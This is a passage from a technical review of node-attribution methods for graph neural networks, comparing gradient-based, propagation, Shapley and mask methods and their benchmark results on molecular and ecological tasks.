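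The best example of a discovery comes from ranking distances instead of atoms. Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a committor network for alanine dipeptide on all 45 distances between heavy atoms. They multiplied each distance's absolute derivative by its standard deviation, using only structures with *q* between 0.4 and 0.6. The distances O1–Cβ and O1–Cα stood out.

Together, the two distances indicate how far O1 lies above or below the plane through N1, C2 and Cβ, though neither is a natural way to describe the molecule. Kang and colleagues worked out this geometry from the gradient ranking and trained a new network on the height alone. The variational minimum, which doesn't use the ranking, confirmed their choice. It was 1.2 for the height, compared with 1.1 for all 45 distances and 3.4 for φ and θ. An artificial force along this height also drove the molecule back and forth between its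 stable states many times.

In the same paper, Kang and colleagues applied the method to chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids that folds into a hairpin. The top-ranked distances were between amino acids 2 and 6 and between 3 and 8. Surprisingly, distances that describe the bend of the hairpin ranked low. Many unfolded structures already have the bend, so it doesn't determine whether the protein folds. When they grouped the transition structures, they found a hydrogen bond between amino acids 3 and 6 in one group and between 3 and 8 in the other. The inputs contained no hydrogen bonds, so the high rank of the 3–8 distance was a useful hint of the bond there, though they recognised its meaning only after the grouping.

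Their third ranking is for a light-switchable molecule in which a ring closes and a proton moves from one oxygen to another. The bond that closes the ring ranked first, as expected, but the distance between the two oxygens was not among the top four. Kang and colleagues explain that the other three distances in the top four describe how the molecule changes shape to bring the oxygens together. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the result, and a high rank for the oxygen distance would have seemed just as natural.

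Researchers could test an atom ranking the same way as the height of O1. They would choose a variable based on the top-ranked atoms before looking at the known answer, train a small network on that variable alone, and compare its variational minimum with those of variables based on lower-ranked atoms. This would need no new simulation for Trp-cage, because the 208-microsecond trajectory already contains the folding events.

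## How do other methods attribute a prediction to nodes?

The gradient norm is one of more than a dozen ways to score the nodes of a graph. Most of the others are meant to fix one of its faults, often that it gives saturated inputs a score of zero. Many need something extra, such as a baseline or a second model to train.

The saturated function from earlier shows how they differ:

$$y=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)+0.1\,x_3$$

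At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.1, and the baseline is zero for every node. Some methods give different scores for different networks that compute the same function, so the table includes two ways to build the first term from ReLUs. With $s=x_1+x_2$, the one-ReLU network computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$, and the two-ReLU network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. They agree for all non-negative inputs. The last column gives the approximate number of times each method runs the network on a graph with *n* nodes.

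| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20–300 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Guided backpropagation, one ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation, two ReLUs | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
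| Grad-CAM, saturation in the readout | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, saturation in message passing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, one ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, two ReLUs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | *n* + 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2^n$ |
| Learned mask | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | hundreds |

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

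The simplest change is to multiply the gradient by the input. *SEEN* (Cho, Oh and Jeon, 2021) multiplies each of a node's features by its derivative and adds up the products. Unlike a norm, the result has a sign. Akita and colleagues used signed scores to colour atoms red if they raise the predicted solubility and blue if they lower it. Benzene rings, which repel water, came out blue.

Gradient times input estimates how much of the output would disappear if the node returned to its baseline. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way, so saturated nodes still get zero. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average slope between the baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ and the input $\mathbf{x}$:

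$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, $x_1+x_2$ reaches 1 halfway along the line. The derivative for $x_1$ is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 0.5. The integral adds up every change in the output along the line, so the attributions are complete and sum to $f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral. Users can check whether they have used enough steps by comparing the total of the attributions with the change in output.

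The attributions depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), the first term is already saturated, and the attributions are 0, 0 and 0.1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) also covers random baselines, where the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

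Among methods based on a single path, only Integrated Gradients always gives interchangeable inputs the same credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

Completeness lets users add up contributions by group. For one molecule in a drug-screening model, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the prediction and all other pairs −3 percent. In another network, several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This exposed a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom and pair features.

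The method works less well for atomic positions, because the straight line from a reference structure passes through impossible structures. If a group of atoms turns by 120° about a bond, the midpoint of the line puts each atom at half its proper distance from the axis. Integrating along a simulated trajectory from state A to state B would avoid this, and the atoms' contributions would still add up to the change in the committor, since completeness holds for any path. The user would have to align the snapshots first, because drift of the whole molecule changes how much of the prediction is attributed to each atom.

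### Averaging over noise or over models

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This corrects for saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank above $x_3$ when the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 0.55.

The original method averages the gradients, whereas Akita and colleagues average their norms. For the function $x_1+0.1\sin(16\pi x_2)$ from the discussion of variance, noise of 0.1 brings the average gradient of the sine term almost to zero, but its average norm stays over three times that of $x_1$. Averaging norms therefore makes a noisy score reproducible but doesn't remove the sine term's effect on it.

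Akita and colleagues also object that an atom with noisy features does not correspond to any real atom. This objection does not apply to noisy positions. Averaging over the snapshots of a simulation resembles SmoothGrad, with thermal motion in place of artificial noise.

BayesGrad keeps the input fixed and averages over *M* versions of the network:

$$\bar{s}_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x};W^{(m)})}{\partial\mathbf{x}_i}\right\rVert$$

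Ideally, the weights $W^{(m)}$ would be drawn at random from the weights that are plausible given the training data. Akita and colleagues approximate this with dropout, which sets randomly chosen weights to zero. They train the network with dropout and leave it on while scoring, which gives them 100 versions of the network without retraining. With only 1,000 training compounds, this made the accuracy of the atom scores vary less than half as much between models.

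Averaging gradients over several models helps with redundant inputs. The two equally accurate models from earlier have weights (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). Their average gradient norm is 2 for both inputs, so the inputs tie. Averaging the signed gradients gives 0.5 for both, which matches an even split of the credit. Dropout is a weaker test than retraining because all versions of one network may share its accidental preference for one input. Averaging does not fix saturation if every version has learned the same flat function.

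A tie may be the best available answer for collinear inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across models and complete all at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs, which is different from the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The paper's remedy also averages over an ensemble of models.

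### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients. In the one-ReLU network, the derivative arriving at the ReLU is −1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 0 for every input, including (0.2, 0.2, 1), where both have a true gradient of 1. In the two-ReLU network, the method keeps the +1 at the first ReLU and discards the −1 at the second, so both nodes score 1 even where the function is flat.

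Guided backpropagation therefore lacks implementation invariance, the property that networks with the same outputs have the same attributions. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients have this property. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, uses a milder variant of guided backpropagation that discards negative entries only once, from the final gradient, before taking the norm.

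The same paper adapts Grad-CAM, which uses the node representations after the last message-passing layer instead of the input. Let $F_{k,n}$ be feature *k* of node *n* in that layer, and *N* the number of nodes. The method averages the output's derivative for each feature over all nodes, then uses these averages to weight the features of each node:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{k,n}},\qquad s_n=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k F_{k,n}\Bigr)$$

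If the readout computes the minimum in the example, the derivative is zero and saturation remains. If message passing has instead already stored $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at both of the first two nodes, and the readout adds half of each, both nodes get 0.5. They would also get 0.5 each for the inputs (2, 0, 1), although the second node supplies nothing. Grad-CAM scores the nodes where information ends up, which may not be the nodes it came from. Pope and colleagues also test averaging Grad-CAM scores over all layers. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) uses that average for graphs of cells in tissue images.

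A chemist could apply Grad-CAM to a committor network without choosing a baseline structure. But Grad-CAM's final ReLU would give a score of zero to any atom that lowers the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and passes it back one layer at a time. At each unit, it divides the value among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. The table uses a rule that gives no share to constants. In the one-ReLU network, the output is the constant 1, minus a ReLU value of 0, plus $0.1x_3$. The $x_3$ term is the only nonzero contribution besides the constant, so $x_3$ gets the whole 1.1. In the two-ReLU network, the ReLUs contribute 2 and −1. LRP splits both values equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

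If constants also receive a share, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in both networks. Other rules favour positive contributions, for instance by replacing each weight *w* with $w+\gamma\max(0,w)$. Being able to choose the rule helps with noisy gradients, which LRP handles better than gradient times input according to *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020). However, the ranking then depends on the chosen rule.

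### Scoring walks instead of nodes

Schnake and colleagues object that a score for a node's input may reflect the node's importance only in the first layer, when a node can also matter by passing on information from other nodes. Their method, GNN-LRP, scores whole walks through the graph. It assigns part of the output to a node in the last layer, traces that part back to each node that sent it a message, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

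In the two-layer averaging network on the path a–b–c, inputs of 1, 0 and 4 give a mean-pooled output of 1.435. Because the network is linear, a walk's relevance is the input at its starting node times the factor for each step and for pooling. The walk c → b → a, for example, has a relevance of $4\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=0.22$. Adding up the walks by starting node gives 0.287 for a, 1.148 for c and 0 for b, whose input is zero. Yet walks that include b account for 71 percent of the output.

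Scoring walks takes more computation because there can be so many of them. A graph of ten fully connected nodes with self-loops has 10,000 walks through three layers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the time needed to find the most relevant walks from exponential to polynomial in the number of layers. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* describes a simpler exact algorithm that outperformed the approximate version of this search. For a group of nodes, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) computes the combined relevance of the walks without listing them.

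### Removing nodes one at a time or in every order

Occlusion measures the removal effect directly by setting one node at a time to its baseline. It needs no gradients but misses redundant nodes such as $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Occlusion can also take more runs than Integrated Gradients. *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for the Python library StellarGraph, explains a GNN's classification of one paper in a citation network. Integrated Gradients takes 50 steps, while occlusion takes one run for each of the 202 papers that can affect the prediction. The tutorial describes the two sets of scores as quite consistent, but compares them only by eye.

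Shapley values repair the redundancy problem by averaging over all orders in which the nodes could join the graph. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the nodes in the set *S* have their actual values, node *i* gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In half of the orders, $x_1$ joins before $x_2$ and adds 1, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Shapley values are complete, like Integrated Gradients. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset of nodes, which takes 1,024 runs for ten atoms and about $10^{65}$ for 216 water molecules, so larger graphs require approximations. GraphSVX, which Kakkad and colleagues describe in their survey, removes random groups of nodes and features, fits a weighted linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores.

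All of these methods run the network on graphs with missing or neutral nodes, so for molecules their results depend on the network's predictions for structures unlike its training data.

### Learned masks and subgraph search

Another approach looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. *GNNExplainer* (2019) gives each edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In its common implementation, the quantity to minimise is

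$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,\,f(G_\omega)\bigr)+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}+\beta H(\omega)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which grows when the model's prediction on the masked graph $G_\omega$ differs from its prediction on the original graph. The second penalises large masks, and the third penalises mask weights near 1/2. Jaume and colleagues use a version that masks nodes.

In the example, a node mask trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, α = 0.1 and a small β keeps either $x_1$ or $x_2$, depending on the random starting weights. Keeping both would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The mask also drops $x_3$, because keeping it would reduce the error by only 0.01 but add 0.1 to the penalty. The mask therefore correctly identifies which nodes are enough for the prediction, but ranks their contributions poorly.

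The optimisation may also provide little information beyond the gradient. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves that, without penalties, an edge's best weight is 1 if its derivative is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if it is always negative. In experiments the derivative kept one sign surprisingly often, and in those cases a single backward pass would select the same edges as the full optimisation.

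PGExplainer trains a second network that predicts how likely each edge is to belong to the explanation. The method's main simplification is to treat these edge choices as independent (*Probing GNN Explainers*, 2021). After training, PGExplainer can quickly rate the edges of a new graph, but it does not rate node features.

SubgraphX searches connected subgraphs and computes the Shapley value of each one, treating it as a single unit. In the example, the pair $x_1,x_2$ gets 1, while the pair $x_1,x_3$ gets 0.6. The method therefore captures the joint importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it has to run the network many times for each candidate subgraph.

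### Attention weights

Some GNNs already compute a weight for every message. Kang and colleagues use attention in their network for calcium carbonate, where a small network *g* turns each message into a number and a softmax turns these numbers into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{g(m_{ij})}}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(i)}e^{g(m_{ik})}}$$

Reading these weights takes no extra computation. Kang and colleagues average the weights of messages from water oxygens to the calcium ion and plot them against distance. One peak is at 2.3 Å, the distance of the innermost layer of water. Another is at 2.9 Å, where they place the water molecules that replace a carbonate oxygen in the main dissociation route.

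The second peak is a useful hint because few water molecules are at that distance at any moment, and a plain average over molecules would hide them. But it is weaker as independent evidence because the attention weights and the transition states come from the same trained network.

An attention weight also does not measure an effect on the output. A message of size 0.1 with weight 0.9 adds only 0.09, while a message of size 5 with weight 0.1 adds 0.5. This formula gives a positive weight even to an atom at the cutoff, whose message has faded to zero. The weights on a node's incoming messages always add up to 1, so each tends to shrink as the number of neighbours grows. Information can also bypass attention, because the network adds a node's earlier features to the weighted messages. To measure the effect of the water at 2.9 Å, one could plot its gradient norm against distance in the same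 way.

### A limit on complete methods

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can be useless for predicting how a model behaves near an input. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

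Suppose a user wants to decide from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output. According to the theorem, the worst-case true-positive and true-negative rates of any decision rule add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The main conditions are that the class of models is rich enough to change its slope in a neighbourhood of the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks can, and that the baseline is not confined to that neighbourhood.

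Three functions of a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Complete attribution | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rises from 0 to 2 | falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| stays at 0 | rises to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution must be 1 in every case to satisfy completeness, because the output changes from 0 to 1 and only one input can receive credit. By linearity, the argument also applies to sums of such functions over several nodes.

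The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and its values differ across the three functions. The gradient norm distinguishes only the flat function from the other two. Neither is reliable for larger steps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the changes of interest.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that Integrated Gradients fails for typical networks. Completeness also still holds, so the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

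### Combining many graphs into one ranking

When nodes correspond across graphs, any method's numerical node scores can be averaged, but the meaning of the average depends on the method. With a fixed baseline, average Integrated Gradients or Shapley values add up to the average output minus the baseline output. A node's positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average. Taking absolute values first prevents this but gives up completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference in output.

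If the baseline is in state A, the contributions to a committor prediction add up to about 1 for a snapshot in B and about 0 for one in A, so their average mostly describes the difference between the stable states. If the inputs are dihedral angles, an angle such as θ, which stays nearly flat in both states, could rank low even though it matters at the barrier.

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* builds a score for a whole dataset from Integrated Gradients. A simple score of this kind, derived here from completeness, measures how each node's contribution varies with the output:

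$$c_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{IG}_i,f)}{\mathrm{Var}f}$$

With a fixed baseline, these scores add up to 1 over all nodes. A node that contributes the same amount in every graph gets a score of zero, however large that amount is.

LRP scores are easy to average across graphs if the propagation rule preserves their total. Users can average GNN-LRP scores for walks between the same atoms in the same way. Grad-CAM scores have no fixed total, so graphs with large scores dominate the average unless the user rescales each graph's scores.

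Averaging separately trained masks works poorly when nodes are redundant, because each mask may keep a different node. *GNNExplainer* instead merges several explanations into a typical subgraph. *BrainNNExplainer* (2021) trains one mask for all graphs, which is possible because the nodes are the same brain regions in every patient. The same approach would work for a molecule with a fixed list of atoms. The natural summary of SubgraphX's results is how often each atom appears in the best subgraph.

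When nodes do not correspond across graphs, as with cells in different tissue samples, researchers can compare the nodes' properties instead. Jaume and colleagues select the highest-scoring cell nuclei in each graph and test how well properties such as size and shape separate the tumour types. Kang and colleagues do something similar for interchangeable water molecules by plotting attention against distance.

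## Which methods do best when the right answer is known?

Plain gradients are among the better methods for finding a known pattern in a molecule, but they often highlight atoms in molecules that don't contain the pattern. How they rank against other methods depends on the network's final layers and on how the test scores an attribution. The tests below are only indirect evidence about the node sensitivity score, because they all use gradients with respect to node features, such as an atom's element, and none averages position gradients over the snapshots of a simulation.

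### Early tests

Baldassarre and Azizpour's disease model has a known answer, since the rules of infection determine who can infect whom, but they compared methods on individual cases and gave no scores. In their solubility maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, hydroxyl groups raise the predicted solubility and flat carbon rings lower it. Chemists would expect this, but nobody knows the exact contribution of each atom, so the agreement shows only that the maps are plausible.

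In 2019, Pope and colleagues published the first numerical comparison in this group of studies. They had no known right answers to check the scores against, so they measured fidelity, the loss of accuracy after hiding every node with a score above 0.01. Their gradient score is the norm of the positive part of the gradient.

| Task | Fidelity, gradient norm | Fidelity, Grad-CAM | Nodes the gradient flags |
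|---|---|---|---|
| Country or urban scene | 0.40 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 0.40 | 0.25 | 86% |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 0.19 | 0.17 | 99.8% |
| Inhibiting the enzyme β-secretase | 0.38 | 0.36 | 99.7% |
| Activating the estrogen receptor | 0.53 | 0.11 | 99.8% |

The gradient norm has the highest or joint highest fidelity of the five methods on every task. But on the molecules it marks almost every atom as important, so the test hides nearly the whole molecule and provides little information about how well the gradient ranks atoms. This is partly because the threshold is low. Pope and colleagues scale the scores to add up to 1 over all atoms and both classes, so the average score in a 25-atom molecule is 0.02, and an atom needs only half that to count as important.

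The atoms flagged by the gradient method were also nearly the same for both classes. The two sets differed by less than 1 percent on every task, compared with almost 100 percent for Grad-CAM. Each atom has 75 features, and a feature that lowers the score of one class often raises the score of the other. Discarding the negative gradient entries still leaves most atoms with some positive entries for each class.

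*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared attribution methods on tasks whose right answers can be computed. Some of these tasks, such as detecting a benzene ring or the combination of a fluoride and a carbonyl group, came from earlier work by McCloskey and colleagues. The study trained many versions of each network and kept the most accurate tenth. Integrated Gradients and CAM, a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM, located the right atoms best. The study tested gradient times input but not the plain gradient.

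Two other findings from the same paper matter for any gradient method. Networks with random weights gave attributions no better than chance, so the network's architecture alone does not explain the methods' success. Attributions also became less accurate late in training, even when the network was not overfitting, so the most accurate network does not always give the most accurate attributions.

### Finding a pattern in real molecules

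*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) presents the largest recent chemistry benchmark with trained networks. It has 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus or any halogen. Two are to detect larger structures, namely indole (a pair of fused rings) and PAINS (a list of 480 patterns that cause false positives in drug screening). The last two concern the number and size of rings.

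For molecules that contain the pattern, each method is graded by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen atom of the pattern above a randomly chosen atom outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. For molecules without the pattern, no atom should stand out, so a method passes if no atom's score falls outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half.

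The table gives averages over the seven tasks for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the most accurate architecture in the study.

| Method | AUROC, pattern present | Pass rate, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.83 | 0.48 |
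| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FlowX | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, FlowX follows contributions along message paths, and PGMExplainer fits a statistical model to the effects of random changes. Scores typically vary by about 0.1 between tasks, so the small differences among the top five methods mean little. Still, the plain gradient performs as well as Integrated Gradients, which takes far more computation, and clearly better than GNNExplainer.

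The plain gradient fails on about half of the molecules without the pattern. Proszewska and colleagues explain that the output is still more sensitive to some atoms than to others, even when none is relevant. For instance, in a molecule without boron, making one atom slightly more like boron may raise the output more than doing the same to another. The gradient measures this response correctly, but a chemist who sees the highlighted atom could wrongly conclude that the network had found something there.

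The pass rate also depends on the definition of an outlier. For the plain gradient, it rises from 0.29 to 0.88 as the allowed distance grows from 1 to 3 times the width of the middle half. The order of the methods changes much less, so it is more reliable than any single pass rate. A method that gave every atom the same score would pass every time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so neither column is enough by itself.

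Gradients do worse on bonds, with an AUROC of 0.67 and a pass rate of 0.31. On the ring and structure tasks, architectures that made better predictions also tended to give better atom attributions (correlations of 0.50 to 0.93). On the three single-element tasks, the correlation was close to zero.

### Networks with weights set by hand

If an attribution misses the pattern in a trained network, the method may have failed or the network may not use the pattern. *WOMBAT* removes this ambiguity by using 14 networks with weights set by hand. Each network detects one small chemical pattern, and all of them classified millions of test molecules without error.

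Each network comes with two alternative readouts. Let $p_i$ be a number that is positive only if node *i* has detected the complete pattern. The readouts are

$$r_1=\max_i\,p_i,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1-\prod_i\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Bigr)$$

Both make the same decision for every molecule tested, but the plain gradient works with only one of them.

| Method | Mean AUROC, $r_1$ | Mean AUROC, $r_2$ |
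|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The reason is saturation. If a molecule contains the pattern, $p_i$ is at least 1 at some atom, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)$ is zero and stays zero when $p_i$ increases. This makes the product zero and the output 1. Small changes at the other atoms have no effect because their factors are multiplied by zero. At exactly $p_i=1$ the ReLU has a kink, but standard software sets the slope there to zero. The gradient is therefore zero at every atom, and all atoms tie.

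With $r_1$, most of the errors occur instead because the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy of the pattern when a molecule contains several, and the test counts the atoms of the other copies as missed. The lowest AUROC, 0.870, is for a very common pattern, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours.

On molecules without the pattern, the plain gradient had a pass rate of 0.51 in the trained networks but passed every time in the hand-set ones. There, an incomplete pattern leaves a zero factor in every $p_i$, so the gradient is zero throughout the molecule. Whether the gradient highlights irrelevant atoms therefore depends on how the network responds to molecules that lack the pattern.

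These networks show that a failure can happen, but they don't show how often it happens in trained networks, and *WOMBAT* warns against using its scores to rank methods. Small design choices can also hurt the best methods. For one pattern, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule. After the researchers added layers that only pass messages along, without changing the predictions, it ranked them perfectly in 7.6 percent of molecules.

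### Share of the score or position in the ranking

A method can rank a correct node first and still put little of its total score on the correct nodes. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) plants four kinds of signal in synthetic networks and reports both how much of the total score falls on the correct nodes and how often the top-ranked node is one of them.

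| Signal | Share, gradient | Share, Integrated Gradients | Top node correct, gradient | Top node correct, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Integrated Gradients puts a larger share of the score on the true nodes in all four cases. But for the needle signal, the plain gradient always ranks a true node first, while Integrated Gradients does so 70 percent of the time.

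The share can be low because many small scores add up. If one true node scores 1 and 265 other nodes score 0.01 each, the true node has only 27 percent of the total, although its score is 100 times that of any other node. Rank matters more than share when choosing the most important atoms, but the share matters for statements such as "these four atoms account for most of the sensitivity".

### Global scores in simulated ecological networks

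The node sensitivity score averages one node's gradients over many graphs. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, average in another direction. They take one large graph and average the attributions of each feature over all nodes, which gives every feature a single global score:

$$\Phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{ij}$$

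Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature *j* at node *i*. The application is a network of plants and pollinating insects, with features such as climate and land use at the place of observation. The output is the average predicted probability that an insect visits a plant.

Anakok and colleagues tested the methods on simulated networks in which they knew whether each feature raised the number of links, lowered it or had no effect. Their gradient score keeps the gradient's sign and averages over noisy copies of the input. They excluded the squared gradient norm because it can't show the direction of an effect.

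The table shows averages over 30 simulations. The AUC is the probability that a feature with a real effect gets a larger absolute score than a feature without one.

| Simulation | Negative effects with correct sign, gradient | Same, Integrated Gradients | AUC, gradient | AUC, gradient × input | AUC, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 50 noise features | 100% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
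| Opposite effects in two groups | 84% | 43% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Imitated field sampling, 50 noise features | 67% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Imitated field sampling, 83 plant groups | 75% | 39% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Of the methods compared, the average gradient best identifies the direction of a feature's effect, but it is poor at identifying which features matter. Its AUC of 0.16 means that features with no effect usually ranked above features that had one. Differences in spread can't explain this, because all the features have the same standard deviation.

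Integrated Gradients and gradient times input usually separate real features from noise better, but in the simple network they gave almost every negative effect a positive sign. This is probably because the scores are averaged over nodes. Suppose the output falls by 2 for every unit increase in a feature, and the feature is +1 at half of the nodes and −1 at the rest. The contributions are then −2 and +2, which average to zero. In a non-linear network, the average may not be exactly zero, but its sign doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the output.

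Anakok and colleagues conclude that combining methods can recover both the direction and the size of an effect if each feature acts the same way everywhere. When a feature had opposite effects in different groups of nodes, no method was reliable. In the two-group simulation, the network was not given the nodes' group as an input, so it may not have learned the effects. In the most complex simulation, the network was given each node's plant, but all methods separated real features from noise only about as well as chance.

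### Does the network use the planted answer?

As Faber and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a correct attribution scores badly if the network uses only part of the planted pattern. Suppose the network needs only two of the pattern's five atoms. A perfect attribution gives those two a positive score and every other atom zero. The two atoms then outrank all atoms outside the pattern, while the other three tie with the atoms outside it. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.7. A method that wrongly highlighted all five atoms would score 1. Low scores in a benchmark with trained networks can therefore mean that the network learned a shortcut.

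Proszewska and colleagues tested for shortcuts by replacing the atoms of each pattern with carbon. They measured the networks' performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of patterns found with the share of detections that are correct.

| Task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogens | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

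This is convincing evidence that the network uses the right atoms for the three single-element tasks. The remaining 39.6 for PAINS shows that the network can often give the original answer without the pattern's original elements, so attribution errors on that task are harder to interpret.

The indole test changes only the nitrogen, because the other eight ring atoms are already carbon. The drop therefore shows that the network depends on the nitrogen, but not that it uses all eight carbons, which the benchmark also counts as part of the answer. Replacing the carbons one at a time would be a more complete test, though few of the resulting molecules would make chemical sense.

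Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues instead deliberately created a shortcut. They trained networks to detect one chemical group, but let a second group accompany it in more and more of the training molecules. As the overlap increased, the networks began to detect the combination of the two groups, so a good attribution method should have started to highlight both. CAM and Integrated Gradients did so most consistently in two of the architectures. Setting the weights by hand, as in *WOMBAT*, avoids the problem entirely, but the resulting networks are unlike those that chemists train.

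### Testing by removal

Most real datasets have no known answer for which atoms matter, so researchers often measure fidelity instead. They remove the top-ranked nodes and measure how much the prediction changes, or keep only those nodes and check whether the prediction stays the same. The main objection is that a network may change its prediction because the damaged graph is unlike its training data, rather than because the graph lost important information.

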